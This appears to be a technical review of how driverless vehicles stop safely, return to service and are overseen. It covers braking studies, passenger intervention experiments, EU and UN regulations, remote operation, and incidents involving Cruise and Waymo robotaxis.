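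A fleet can meet its average risk target even if some of its stops are seriously dangerous. Passengers in a car stranded in the fast lane at night face the same risk however rarely such stops happen, and the car is not in a safe state while it stands there.

*Automated vehicles* therefore suggests restricting the operational design domain to places where the manoeuvre would end at an acceptable level of risk. A vehicle would then avoid a stretch of motorway with no shoulder, even if it could drive there well. This principle is sound but could be expensive, because a single long set of roadworks without a shoulder could close a freight route. The paper also suggests letting the vehicle drive a little further to a better place, which the brake example supports when the remaining equipment is healthy.

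### Warning others, braking and securing the vehicle

The European Commission requires the vehicle to signal its intention to its occupants and to other road users, for example with hazard lights. These show that something is wrong but not where the vehicle is going. A vehicle pulling onto the shoulder also needs its indicator, which normally uses the same lamps, so the designer has to decide when to switch from one signal to the other.

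The vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres to stop, and one at 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The vehicle may brake harder after a severe failure. Shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers are limited to 2.4 m/s² in normal driving, unless traffic rules specify otherwise. They may brake harder in an emergency, but their designers have to weigh the risk of a collision against the risk of passengers falling.

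Once the vehicle has stopped, it must not roll away. Under draft UN guidance, it should apply its parking brake and could also use its hazard lights. A mechanical parking brake is better than the main brakes for holding the vehicle because it keeps working if the battery runs down.

Passengers may also need to get out. If they requested the stop in an emergency, the EU regulation requires automatic doors to unlock once it is safe, and passengers must have some way to leave a stationary vehicle. On a motorway, the doors on the traffic side may not be safe to open for some time.

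### Braking after a lost connection

The simplest manoeuvre is to brake in a straight line. Some remotely driven cars have no automated driving system on board, so this may be all they can do when the radio link fails. The first section mentioned a simulation of such a stop, from *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers used drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They picked pairs of vehicles in which one was clearly following the other and used each video frame of each pair as a starting point, which gave about 186,000 scenes. In every scene, the vehicle in front lost its connection and braked to a standstill. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and could brake at up to 3.41 m/s², which the researchers chose as a compromise between ordinary and emergency braking.

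Two models represent the following driver. One always brakes at the full 3.41 m/s² after the delay. The other adjusts its braking to the gap and the difference in speed, so it often brakes more gently at first. The ranges in the table show the results of both models.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
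|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Arithmetic explains much of the first column. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the extra distance the one behind travels equals its speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h with a 1.5-second reaction, that is 21 metres, so the vehicles collide if the gap between them was smaller. The results therefore mainly show how closely people follow one another in towns, which no change to the remotely driven car will alter.

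Harder braking by both vehicles didn't help either. When the researchers raised the braking limit to 6.5 m/s² for both, with a one-second reaction time, about 10 per cent of scenes ended in a collision, up from 9 per cent.

These percentages are not crash rates, because Brettin and colleagues did not model how often connections fail or how often someone is following closely when they do. Many of the scenes are consecutive frames of the same pair of vehicles, so there are far fewer than 186,000 independent cases. The longest reaction times are cautious, since one source the researchers cite uses 2 seconds to cover the "overwhelming majority" of drivers. The simulated drivers also could not swerve and had no automatic emergency braking. But even a one-second reaction produced collisions in about one scene in twelve.

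Braking more gently reduces rear-end collisions, but the car travels farther before it stops, which creates a danger in front. From 50 km/h, it needs about 28 metres to stop when decelerating at 3.41 m/s² and 57 metres at 1.71 m/s². Nobody is watching the road over this distance, and the car may drift out of its lane.

Researchers in Munich have proposed a partial solution called the *free corridor*. The remote operator's screen shows the path the car would follow if the connection failed, and the operator has to drive so that this path stays clear. As with the Safe Halt system in the previous section, the vehicle has an escape path before anything goes wrong. A short corridor forces the car to brake hard, which again risks a rear-end collision, but a long one may be impossible to keep clear on a street with parked cars, and a pedestrian can still step into it.

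The results also matter for driverless cars with their own sensors. The EU's figure of 4 m/s² is higher than the 3.41 m/s² in the simulation, so a car that meets it could still surprise the driver behind. A car that can measure the gap behind it should brake more gently when a vehicle is close behind, provided the road ahead is clear.

### Passengers who take the wheel

Another problem in a car with a steering wheel and pedals is that the person in the driver's seat may disagree with the manoeuvre. Karakaya studied this in four experiments in which an automated car met an obstacle on a three-lane motorway.

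In the first study, 49 people watched videos of different manoeuvres and generally preferred changing lanes to stopping. When the car was in the right-hand lane, about 12 per cent preferred to stop there and about 37 per cent on the hard shoulder.

In the second experiment, 56 people used a driving simulator. The car announced that it would stop, either in its lane or on the shoulder, and could do so without help. About 64 per cent of participants still intervened at least once, on average six seconds after the announcement began. Most tried to overtake the obstacle on the left. Four of them had collisions because they did not notice traffic approaching from behind.

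Karakaya disconnected the pedals for some participants, expecting this to reduce the risk. These participants intervened about as often as the others. The steering wheel still worked if they pushed hard enough, so some forced the car into the next lane, where they could neither accelerate nor brake. This group had more dangerous events in total than the others. Karakaya concludes that to block the driver from intervening, designers must disconnect the steering wheel as well as both pedals, which requires fully electronic steering.

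In the third experiment, a head-up display instead showed 36 participants the car's planned path, and one version also recommended what to do. About 73 per cent still intervened at least once. But when the middle lane was occupied, the share who tried to use it fell from 70 to 21 per cent with the recommendations, and more participants stopped on the shoulder or passed the obstacle on the right.

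In the fourth experiment, 35 people drove an ordinary car near automated ones that performed three manoeuvres. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder, less well when it swerved suddenly to the left as if a passenger had taken over, and worst when it stopped in its lane. This ranking covers only how well nearby drivers coped, so it is not a reason for designers to encourage passengers to swerve.

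In real traffic, people might intervene less after months of experience with the system, or more if they were frightened. Participants also had an obvious reason to steer, because there was an obstacle to avoid. They would not have that reason if the car stopped because of a software fault they couldn't see. Even so, the experiments show that a manoeuvre that works in an empty car can fail when someone is in the driver's seat, a problem that a robotaxi without a steering wheel avoids.

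### What the rules leave open

The EU regulation requires the vehicle to stop "in the safest possible place", taking into account the surrounding traffic and the road. It does not rank the places. As worded, it does not excuse a vehicle for stopping in the lane because its driving system is poorly equipped, which brings the requirement close to the "expected" condition proposed in the Stanford essay. But the regulation also requires the vehicle to allow for any loss of braking or steering performance. Its definitions are less careful, since they describe the minimal risk condition as "safe" in one place and as merely reducing the risk of a crash in another. The March 2026 amendment changed several other definitions but not the requirements for the manoeuvre.

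The international standard ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) classifies manoeuvres and gives principles for choosing between them. It sets minimum requirements and tests for only the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop, so a company can meet it with a vehicle that never leaves its lane. *Automated vehicles* describes a draft second part that covers stopping on the shoulder.

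The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries with other systems can write into their own law. UN News reported that the rules require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

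The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should do so or where it should end up. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes. This flexibility makes sense because a car with a broken driveshaft cannot reach the shoulder, but it also means that an approval authority has to judge from the manufacturer's safety case whether a stop in the lane was necessary.

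The reporting rules make this harder to check later. Besides the gap on unsafe stopping places mentioned in the first section, SAE's April comment noted that the draft did not define an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers also would not have to report conflicts with other road users while the vehicle was in the mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs records that the forum amended the fallback requirements again before adopting the regulation in June, so manufacturers should check their duties against the final wording of Regulation 185. The guidance was still on the working group's October 2026 agenda, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

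Regulators need this information to apply the three criteria of Gyllenhammar and colleagues. The European Commission already requires each vehicle to record when it starts the manoeuvre, when and where it reaches the minimal risk condition, and when its driving system is reactivated. A fleet operator could use these records to calculate how often its vehicles stop, how many stop in a traffic lane, and how long they stay there.

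## What has happened when driverless vehicles stopped

Fleet operators publish little about how often their vehicles stop, where, and for how long. Most public evidence comes from incidents serious enough to attract investigators, regulators or reporters. In these incidents, driverless vehicles have made the wrong manoeuvre after a crash, stopped where they blocked other people, stopped in large numbers at once, or kept going when they should have stopped.

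### Cruise, 2023: pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. An outside investigation commissioned by Cruise produced a law firm's report and a technical analysis. Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from both documents (Koopman, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, 2024).

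The car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
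|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 seconds | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 seconds | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
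| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The software responds to a spinning wheel by slowing the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest with the pedestrian still largely beneath it |

The car moved a second time because its software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact, which makes sense after a minor scrape, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's shorter account. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian, and the software lost track of her. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. An error in the car's map also contributed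 to the second movement.

The car stopped after 20 feet only because the pedestrian's body obstructed a wheel and made it spin, which the software classified as a problem with the car's motion. If the wheel had not spun, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. The crash therefore falls outside Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy, and a second computer running the same software would not have prevented it.

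The law firm's report stressed that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan's driver had not hit the pedestrian first. Some staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an event as "unrealistic". Koopman agrees that the point about the Nissan is narrowly true but argues that a driverless car must cope with other people's mistakes. The Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but it took about half a second to respond.

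Koopman's criticism of the second movement is harder to answer, because the car had already stopped and had no urgent reason to move. The software had braked in case the obstacle ahead was a person, but the car drove off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without anyone checking whether it was. Even the technical report conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman would have required remote staff, at a minimum, to approve the movement.

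Waiting for that approval would have carried little risk. On the invented motorway figures in the previous section, a car stopped in its lane adds 2,000 serious crashes per million hours, or about 33 per million one-minute waits. Moving at once would be better only if the chance of seriously injuring someone under or beside the car were below about 1 in 30,000. A car that has just hit what may be a person needs positive evidence that the space underneath is clear to meet that condition, because a person may still be there even if its sensors no longer detect anyone.

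In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their collision-detection software so that the cars would stay put after a crash of this kind. The drawback is that a car may sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump until someone confirms that it can move.

Cruise's handling of the information made matters worse. Its remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. The company then failed to volunteer to regulators that the dragging had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

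### Stops that block emergency vehicles

A car can stop without hitting anything and still put people in danger. In 2026 a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. The car blocked an emergency medical vehicle that was responding, and first responders had to steer the car out of the way by hand. It is unclear how long the car held up the medical crew, or whether the delay affected any of the injured.

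In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) include the Austin case in a table of 11 incidents. They argue that the idea of a minimal risk condition assumes surrounding traffic can adapt to a stopped vehicle, which may not be true at an emergency scene. Other entries describe a driverless car that blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting, and robotaxis in San Francisco that repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and held up buses and trams.

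The researchers chose incidents that were already public, from news reports, a San Francisco transport agency, a court case and a hearing. Five of the 11 entries, including the Cruise crash, come from the hearing. One entry concerns a food-delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine. Some are not about stopping, such as the report that driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires.

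Readers can't calculate a rate from this list. It includes only incidents that someone complained about or a reporter took an interest in, so stops that bothered nobody are missing. The table also gives no total number of stops or miles, so readers can't tell whether the 11 bad stops were out of a thousand, which would be alarming, or ten million, which would be reassuring. Even the count of 11 is uncertain, because the San Francisco entry covers an unspecified number of stops.

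There is still reason to expect more of these incidents than the few that would occur if driverless cars stopped at random times and places. Flashing lights, people in the road and officers directing traffic can all confuse the software, so the emergency that brings an ambulance may also cause a car to stop in front of it. A designer who estimates the danger of a stop from ordinary traffic will miss this added risk.

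Tandon and colleagues want driverless vehicles to recognise people in authority, understand gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff. These abilities would help when a car can still drive but its software cannot work out where to go. They would not help if the steering motor were broken, so first responders also need a quick way to move the car themselves. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Training is useful, but a paramedic or police officer must still deal with the car during an emergency.

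Keeping the cars away is simpler. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and any already inside must leave. This should work well for incidents that last for hours, but it is less useful in the first few minutes, before anyone has sent the order. A car that has already stopped because it cannot find a way through may also be unable to leave.

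### The San Francisco power failure, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and Fortune (2025) reported that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice.

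Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also sent far more confirmation requests than usual within a short time, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting for an answer. Videos showed several standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo acknowledged that the delays contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Police officers were directing traffic by hand, and the city was advising residents to stay home.

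Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic. The service was running again by 6 p.m. on Sunday, according to ABC7 News' *Videos show Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco intersections* (2025).

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But Waymo's account does not include the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of junctions its cars blocked. If one crossing in a hundred involved a long wait, there would have been 70 long waits in a city that was already gridlocked.

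This could happen without any of the cars being faulty. Each request was a sensible precaution, and Waymo says the system had worked in smaller outages. The company had introduced the checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and was still adapting them to the size of its fleet. A shared cause like a power failure makes more cars stop and makes each one wait longer, because they all need the same staff. If ten times as many cars stop and each waits ten times as long, the fleet's total time stopped in the road is a hundred times as long.

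Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, just as testing a plant's shutdown valves one by one would not reveal an air supply too weak to operate them all at once. Power grids can fail in a related way when many generators disconnect at the same time to avoid damage.

Driverless cars have blocked traffic by stopping in groups. Tandon and colleagues describe how around ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. Cruise, which operated them, blamed a large event for overloading the mobile network. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Pulling over in a storm is reasonable for one car, but a designer also has to check that every car in the area has room to do it.

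After the power failure, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the update was going out to the whole fleet. The update makes the trigger for stopping less sensitive. Stopping is riskier when hundreds of cars might do it at once, so by the rule in the second section, each car should need stronger evidence before it stops.

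The drawback is that the update removes some human checks when junctions are unusually confusing. An officer may be directing traffic, or other drivers may be ignoring the four-way-stop rule. Waymo could also have added remote staff, but it would need a great many to cover a rare surge.

Koopman took a harder line, arguing in a news report carried by LexisNexis that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. This is a reasonable demand. During the blackout, Waymo could still tell its cars to park and send them back to their depots. An earthquake could cut the mobile network and damage roads, so the cars might have to find somewhere to stop without instructions, just when fire engines most needed the streets.

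### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026

In 2026 Waymo's main difficulty on freeways was that its cars kept driving when they should not have, repeatedly entering lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
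| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight more incidents |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Highway 280 |
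| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes the spring incidents. It gives two causes, which could occur together. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Either could happen in a car with nothing broken, and a fallback does not help if the software does not detect a condition that triggers it.

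Waymo responded to the June recall with software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), the company said it had "identified an area of improvement" and had already restricted freeway driving voluntarily.

Slowing down is a sensible response to weak evidence, because stopping on a freeway is dangerous. Suppose that one in every 1,000 cars that pass cones is about to enter a closed lane, and that each entry has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious crash. Continuing would then cause 10 serious crashes per million cars. If every car stopped in its lane, there would be about 1,060, using the invented figures in the previous section. A car that slows down has more time to collect evidence and is less dangerous if it does enter the closed lane.

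The June software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on that last day to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered another closure. It is impossible to tell from these numbers alone whether the June software made such entries rarer, because the number of entries also depends on how far the cars drove on freeways and how many closures they met.

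In the Highway 280 incident, police were performing a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while crews clear debris or deal with a crash. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that drivers who have never seen one tend to slow down and stay behind the police. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules, and expects Waymo to deal with such situations one recall at a time. Under that approach, road workers could be at risk when a new situation first occurs.

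California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and its Department of Motor Vehicles called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars had again entered active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo had also restricted freeway trips in its other markets.

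The two November recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The June recall was smaller because it covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. One November recall deals with closed freeway lanes, and the other with junctions where a person directs traffic, because some cars did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. Waymo had already fixed that fault with new software when it filed the recall. It described both recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology.

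At the end of November, Waymo had no permanent fix for cars entering closed freeway lanes, so it narrowed their operational design domain to exclude freeways. This is the most dependable remedy available because it keeps the cars away from those lanes entirely. However, it also removes the fastest routes from the service and doesn't address closed lanes on ordinary streets.

Two other Waymo recalls involved cars that responded to a hazard, but not enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. A test that checks only whether the car brakes would miss both faults.

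### What the crash statistics leave out

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had been involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have had 1,080 over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 194. That is nearly 900 fewer injury crashes, and even half that reduction would outweigh a good deal of obstruction.

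The crash-rate comparison leaves out an ambulance stuck behind a stationary robotaxi, even if the patient dies, and a car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone. If another driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, that crash may be left out too, because the robotaxi touched nothing. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about fallbacks, though it is good evidence about crashes. A fleet could reduce its crash rate by stopping at the slightest doubt while obstructing traffic more.

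None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn led to a collision or injury, but this is also weak evidence that the risk was low. If each entry had a 20 per cent chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in 11 entries. The true risk could therefore be quite high, although 11 incidents are too few to show that it was. The California DMV had good reason to act before a worker was hurt.

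An average over many miles is also a poor guide to rare events that affect a whole fleet. Nearly all of the 270 million miles were driven on ordinary days. A single day on which a thousand cars blocked streets after an earthquake would hardly change the mileage or, perhaps, the number of crashes, but it could do enormous harm. The distance is also too short for a precise comparison of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly one per 80 million miles, so average human driving would produce only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo analysed.

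People also block ambulances, ignore police officers and drive into roadworks, but cities rarely record how often this happens per mile, so there is no good human baseline for obstruction. Waymo's cars might be worse than human drivers in this respect, or just more conspicuous. Emergency services could help settle the question by logging every stationary vehicle that delays them, whether or not it has a driver, and how many minutes they lose.

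## Leaving the fallback state and the people still needed

A driverless car that has stopped on the hard shoulder has finished its minimal-risk manoeuvre but is still stranded, possibly with passengers inside. It can rejoin the traffic, limp to a better place, or wait for someone to collect it. A remote operator usually decides which. Wolfgang Kröger and Leon Brettin point out in *Automated vehicles* that most research on these manoeuvres ends when the vehicle stops, and examine what happens next. They write about privately owned cars, but robotaxi fleets face the same decision.

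### What the remote operator has to find out

The tasks that Kröger and Brettin list amount to four questions.

1. *What has happened?* The operator studies the vehicle's data and its camera views of the cabin and the road, and talks to the passengers if necessary.
2. *Has the cause gone?* A fog bank may have cleared, but a broken sensor will not have repaired itself.
3. *What can the vehicle still do?* A car that has lost its backup power supply may drive normally, but with nothing in reserve. The operator may need the manufacturer's advice before allowing even a short trip.
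4. *Is moving less dangerous than staying?* The answer depends on where the vehicle stands and why it stopped.

If the answers favour moving, the operator approves a plan and then watches how the vehicle performs. Otherwise, the operator arranges for someone to collect it. Most of the information comes from the vehicle itself, so a car that stopped because its sensors failed may be unable to show the operator what is around it.

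| Where the car stopped | Why | What the operator should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | A failure | Limping to the shoulder, if the car still can |
| Motorway lane | Edge of the operational design domain, or an unexpected event | Continuing the trip, with very high priority |
| Motorway shoulder | A failure | Staying, rejoining the traffic, or limping to the next exit |
| Motorway shoulder | Edge of the domain, or an unexpected event | Whether the cause has gone, and whether rejoining fast traffic is worth the risk |
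| Lane on a slower road | Any | Moving aside slowly, unless that is riskier than staying |
| Side of a slower road | Any | Waiting, since there is usually time to arrange recovery |

Moving the car can make matters worse. The radio link may fail halfway and leave the car in a more dangerous position, and other drivers who have got used to a stationary car may be confused when it sets off.

The car is also at risk while the operator checks it. On the invented figures used earlier for motorway stops, a stationary car faces 2,000 serious crashes per million hours in a traffic lane and 40 on the shoulder. Suppose that limping to the shoulder without any checks carries a risk of 300 in a million, and that checking first lowers this to 50. A two-minute check in the lane adds about 67 in a million, for a total of 117, which is still well below 300. If the check takes longer than seven and a half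 minutes, waiting adds more risk than the check removes.

Kröger and Brettin warn that an operator may have to choose between leaving a car in a dangerous place and moving it dangerously, which could also cause legal problems.

### The mistakes operators are likely to make

Kröger and Brettin consider errors by remote operators "rather likely", though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. An operator may go from having little to do to handling several stranded vehicles, perhaps late in a night shift and with incomplete data. This resembles Bainbridge's description of plant operators. Kröger and Brettin base their judgement on reasoning and research from other fields, and did not measure how often remote operators make errors.

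In at least one documented case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report of a US Senate inquiry into seven companies, describes the case, citing the National Transportation Safety Board. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

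That protection works best when the advice conflicts with something the vehicle can detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It works poorly on the question that prompted the request, because a car that cannot tell whether a bus is loading children has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

### How much the vehicle could do alone

Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical to call in a person to make up for the limits of a system meant to remove human error. They think a better-equipped car could check its own condition, work out how to leave its stopping place and drive away. This would require more redundancy, better sensors and more testing of rare situations. They consider it technically feasible but very difficult, and they doubt that engineers can remove all the uncertainty or that every user would accept the result.

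They conclude that outside help is essential, at least while these cars are new. Cars will stop for many reasons, and the right response depends on which one. Some stops will also need a person at the roadside, because a remote operator cannot replace a broken steering motor.

A self-check is most convincing when the car stopped for a reason it can measure, such as heavy rain, because it can detect when the rain has ended. It is least convincing when the car misunderstood the situation. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had nothing broken, so a self-check might well have cleared it to move. A sensible design would let the car resume on its own once a measurable cause has gone, but require a person's approval after a crash or an unexplained stop.

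### Who may allow the vehicle to move

The EU regulation does not make this distinction. It allows a vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition once self-checks "or/and" an operator confirm that the cause is gone, so a manufacturer can leave people out of the decision entirely. The rule for resuming after a crash allows the same choice, which is hard to defend after the Cruise case.

Under the EU rules, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, or ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h using the systems that still work. The operator must not drive, so the automated driving system has to perform the manoeuvre. It is unclear how this fits with the rule that a vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only once the cause of the stop has gone, because a car that needs moving off the road usually still has its fault. One reading is that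 such a short move does not count as leaving the condition, but a manufacturer should settle this with the approval authority in advance.

If the vehicle allows manual driving only for maintenance or after a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the same 6 km/h limit applies. The person driving can stand outside with a remote control, within 10 metres and in direct sight of the vehicle. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment left these rules unchanged, but added that a self-parking car may leave its minimal risk condition if a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it away.

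Other rules give people a larger role. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes operation, so a car that restarts after a successful self-check could comply with the EU regulation but not with the standard. They write that German and Swiss rules require the operator to check the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and approve one. In Germany, the operator must also suggest an alternative if the vehicle requests one, and the automated driving system must accept it. In Switzerland, if the system cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may do so. Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires the operator to contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle enters its minimal risk condition.

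The UN's new regulation is vaguer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a proposal for the regulation's second version, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal calls for the working group to define the types of remote support and specify which of them the regulation covers.

American companies set their own limits on remote driving. Aurora (2026) told Senator Markey that its remote staff cannot drive its trucks. Tesla, replying to the same inquiry, said operators can take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The EU definition of a remote operator would exclude such direct control. Waymo described a tool for moving a stopped car from the lane of a fast road onto the adjacent shoulder, at 2 mph and with fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it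 outside training.

Moving slowly limits the harm from a mistake but keeps the car exposed to traffic for longer. A car needs 22 seconds to cover 20 metres at 2 mph, and less than 5 seconds at 10 mph. Tesla argues that direct control can clear a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. That is a fair argument on a fast road, provided the connection to the car doesn't fail.

### When the remote link fails

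SAE distinguishes *remote assistance*, in which a person advises an automated driving system, from *remote driving*, in which a person performs some or all of the driving in real time. Losing the link is most obviously dangerous during remote driving, but it can also be dangerous during remote assistance if the operator has guided the car somewhere its system was not designed to drive, as in the construction-site example in the first section.

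Brettin and colleagues show that SAE's definitions leave a gap. Exiting the operational design domain would require a fallback, but a car halfway through the construction site has already left that domain, so losing the remote connection there does not count as an exit. SAE also excludes a lost connection from the failures that require a fallback. It refers instead to "failure mitigation", such as stopping in the lane, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. A company could therefore follow the definitions without having decided what the car should do when the connection is lost.

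Developers mostly use network performance to decide where to allow remote operation. Brettin and colleagues argue that a reliable enough connection is almost impossible to guarantee. Even rare dropouts add up across a fleet. If the link fails once in every 1,000 minutes of guided driving, and a fleet needs 500 minutes of guidance a day, one of its cars will lose its guide every two days on average.

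Their remedy is to limit remote operation to places where the vehicle can still perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre by itself, which requires a system dedicated to that manoeuvre. The developer then has to prove claims about the vehicle, which engineers can test, rather than about a mobile network that another company runs.

This can still allow remote operation in places where the car could not have driven alone. A car has to interpret temporary signs and workers' gestures to cross the construction site, but to stop safely there it mainly has to detect people and barriers and find a place where it will not be hit. Driving slowly makes this easier. If the car takes half a second to recognise that the link has failed and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels about 2.4 metres before stopping from 10 km/h, compared with 31 metres from 50 km/h.

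But the remedy rules out help in some places where fleet operators would most like to use it. If a long set of roadworks has no acceptable stopping place, the car must wait at the entrance or take another route, even when the connection is excellent.

Several companies say their vehicles already cope with a lost link. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional and Nuro told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would stop safely by themselves. Markey's office notes that such plans assume the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without guidance. These replies describe how the vehicles should behave but include no test results. A regulator should ask for results from the kinds of places where vehicles request help, because the automated system's confidence is lowest there.

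### Delays on the link and in the queue

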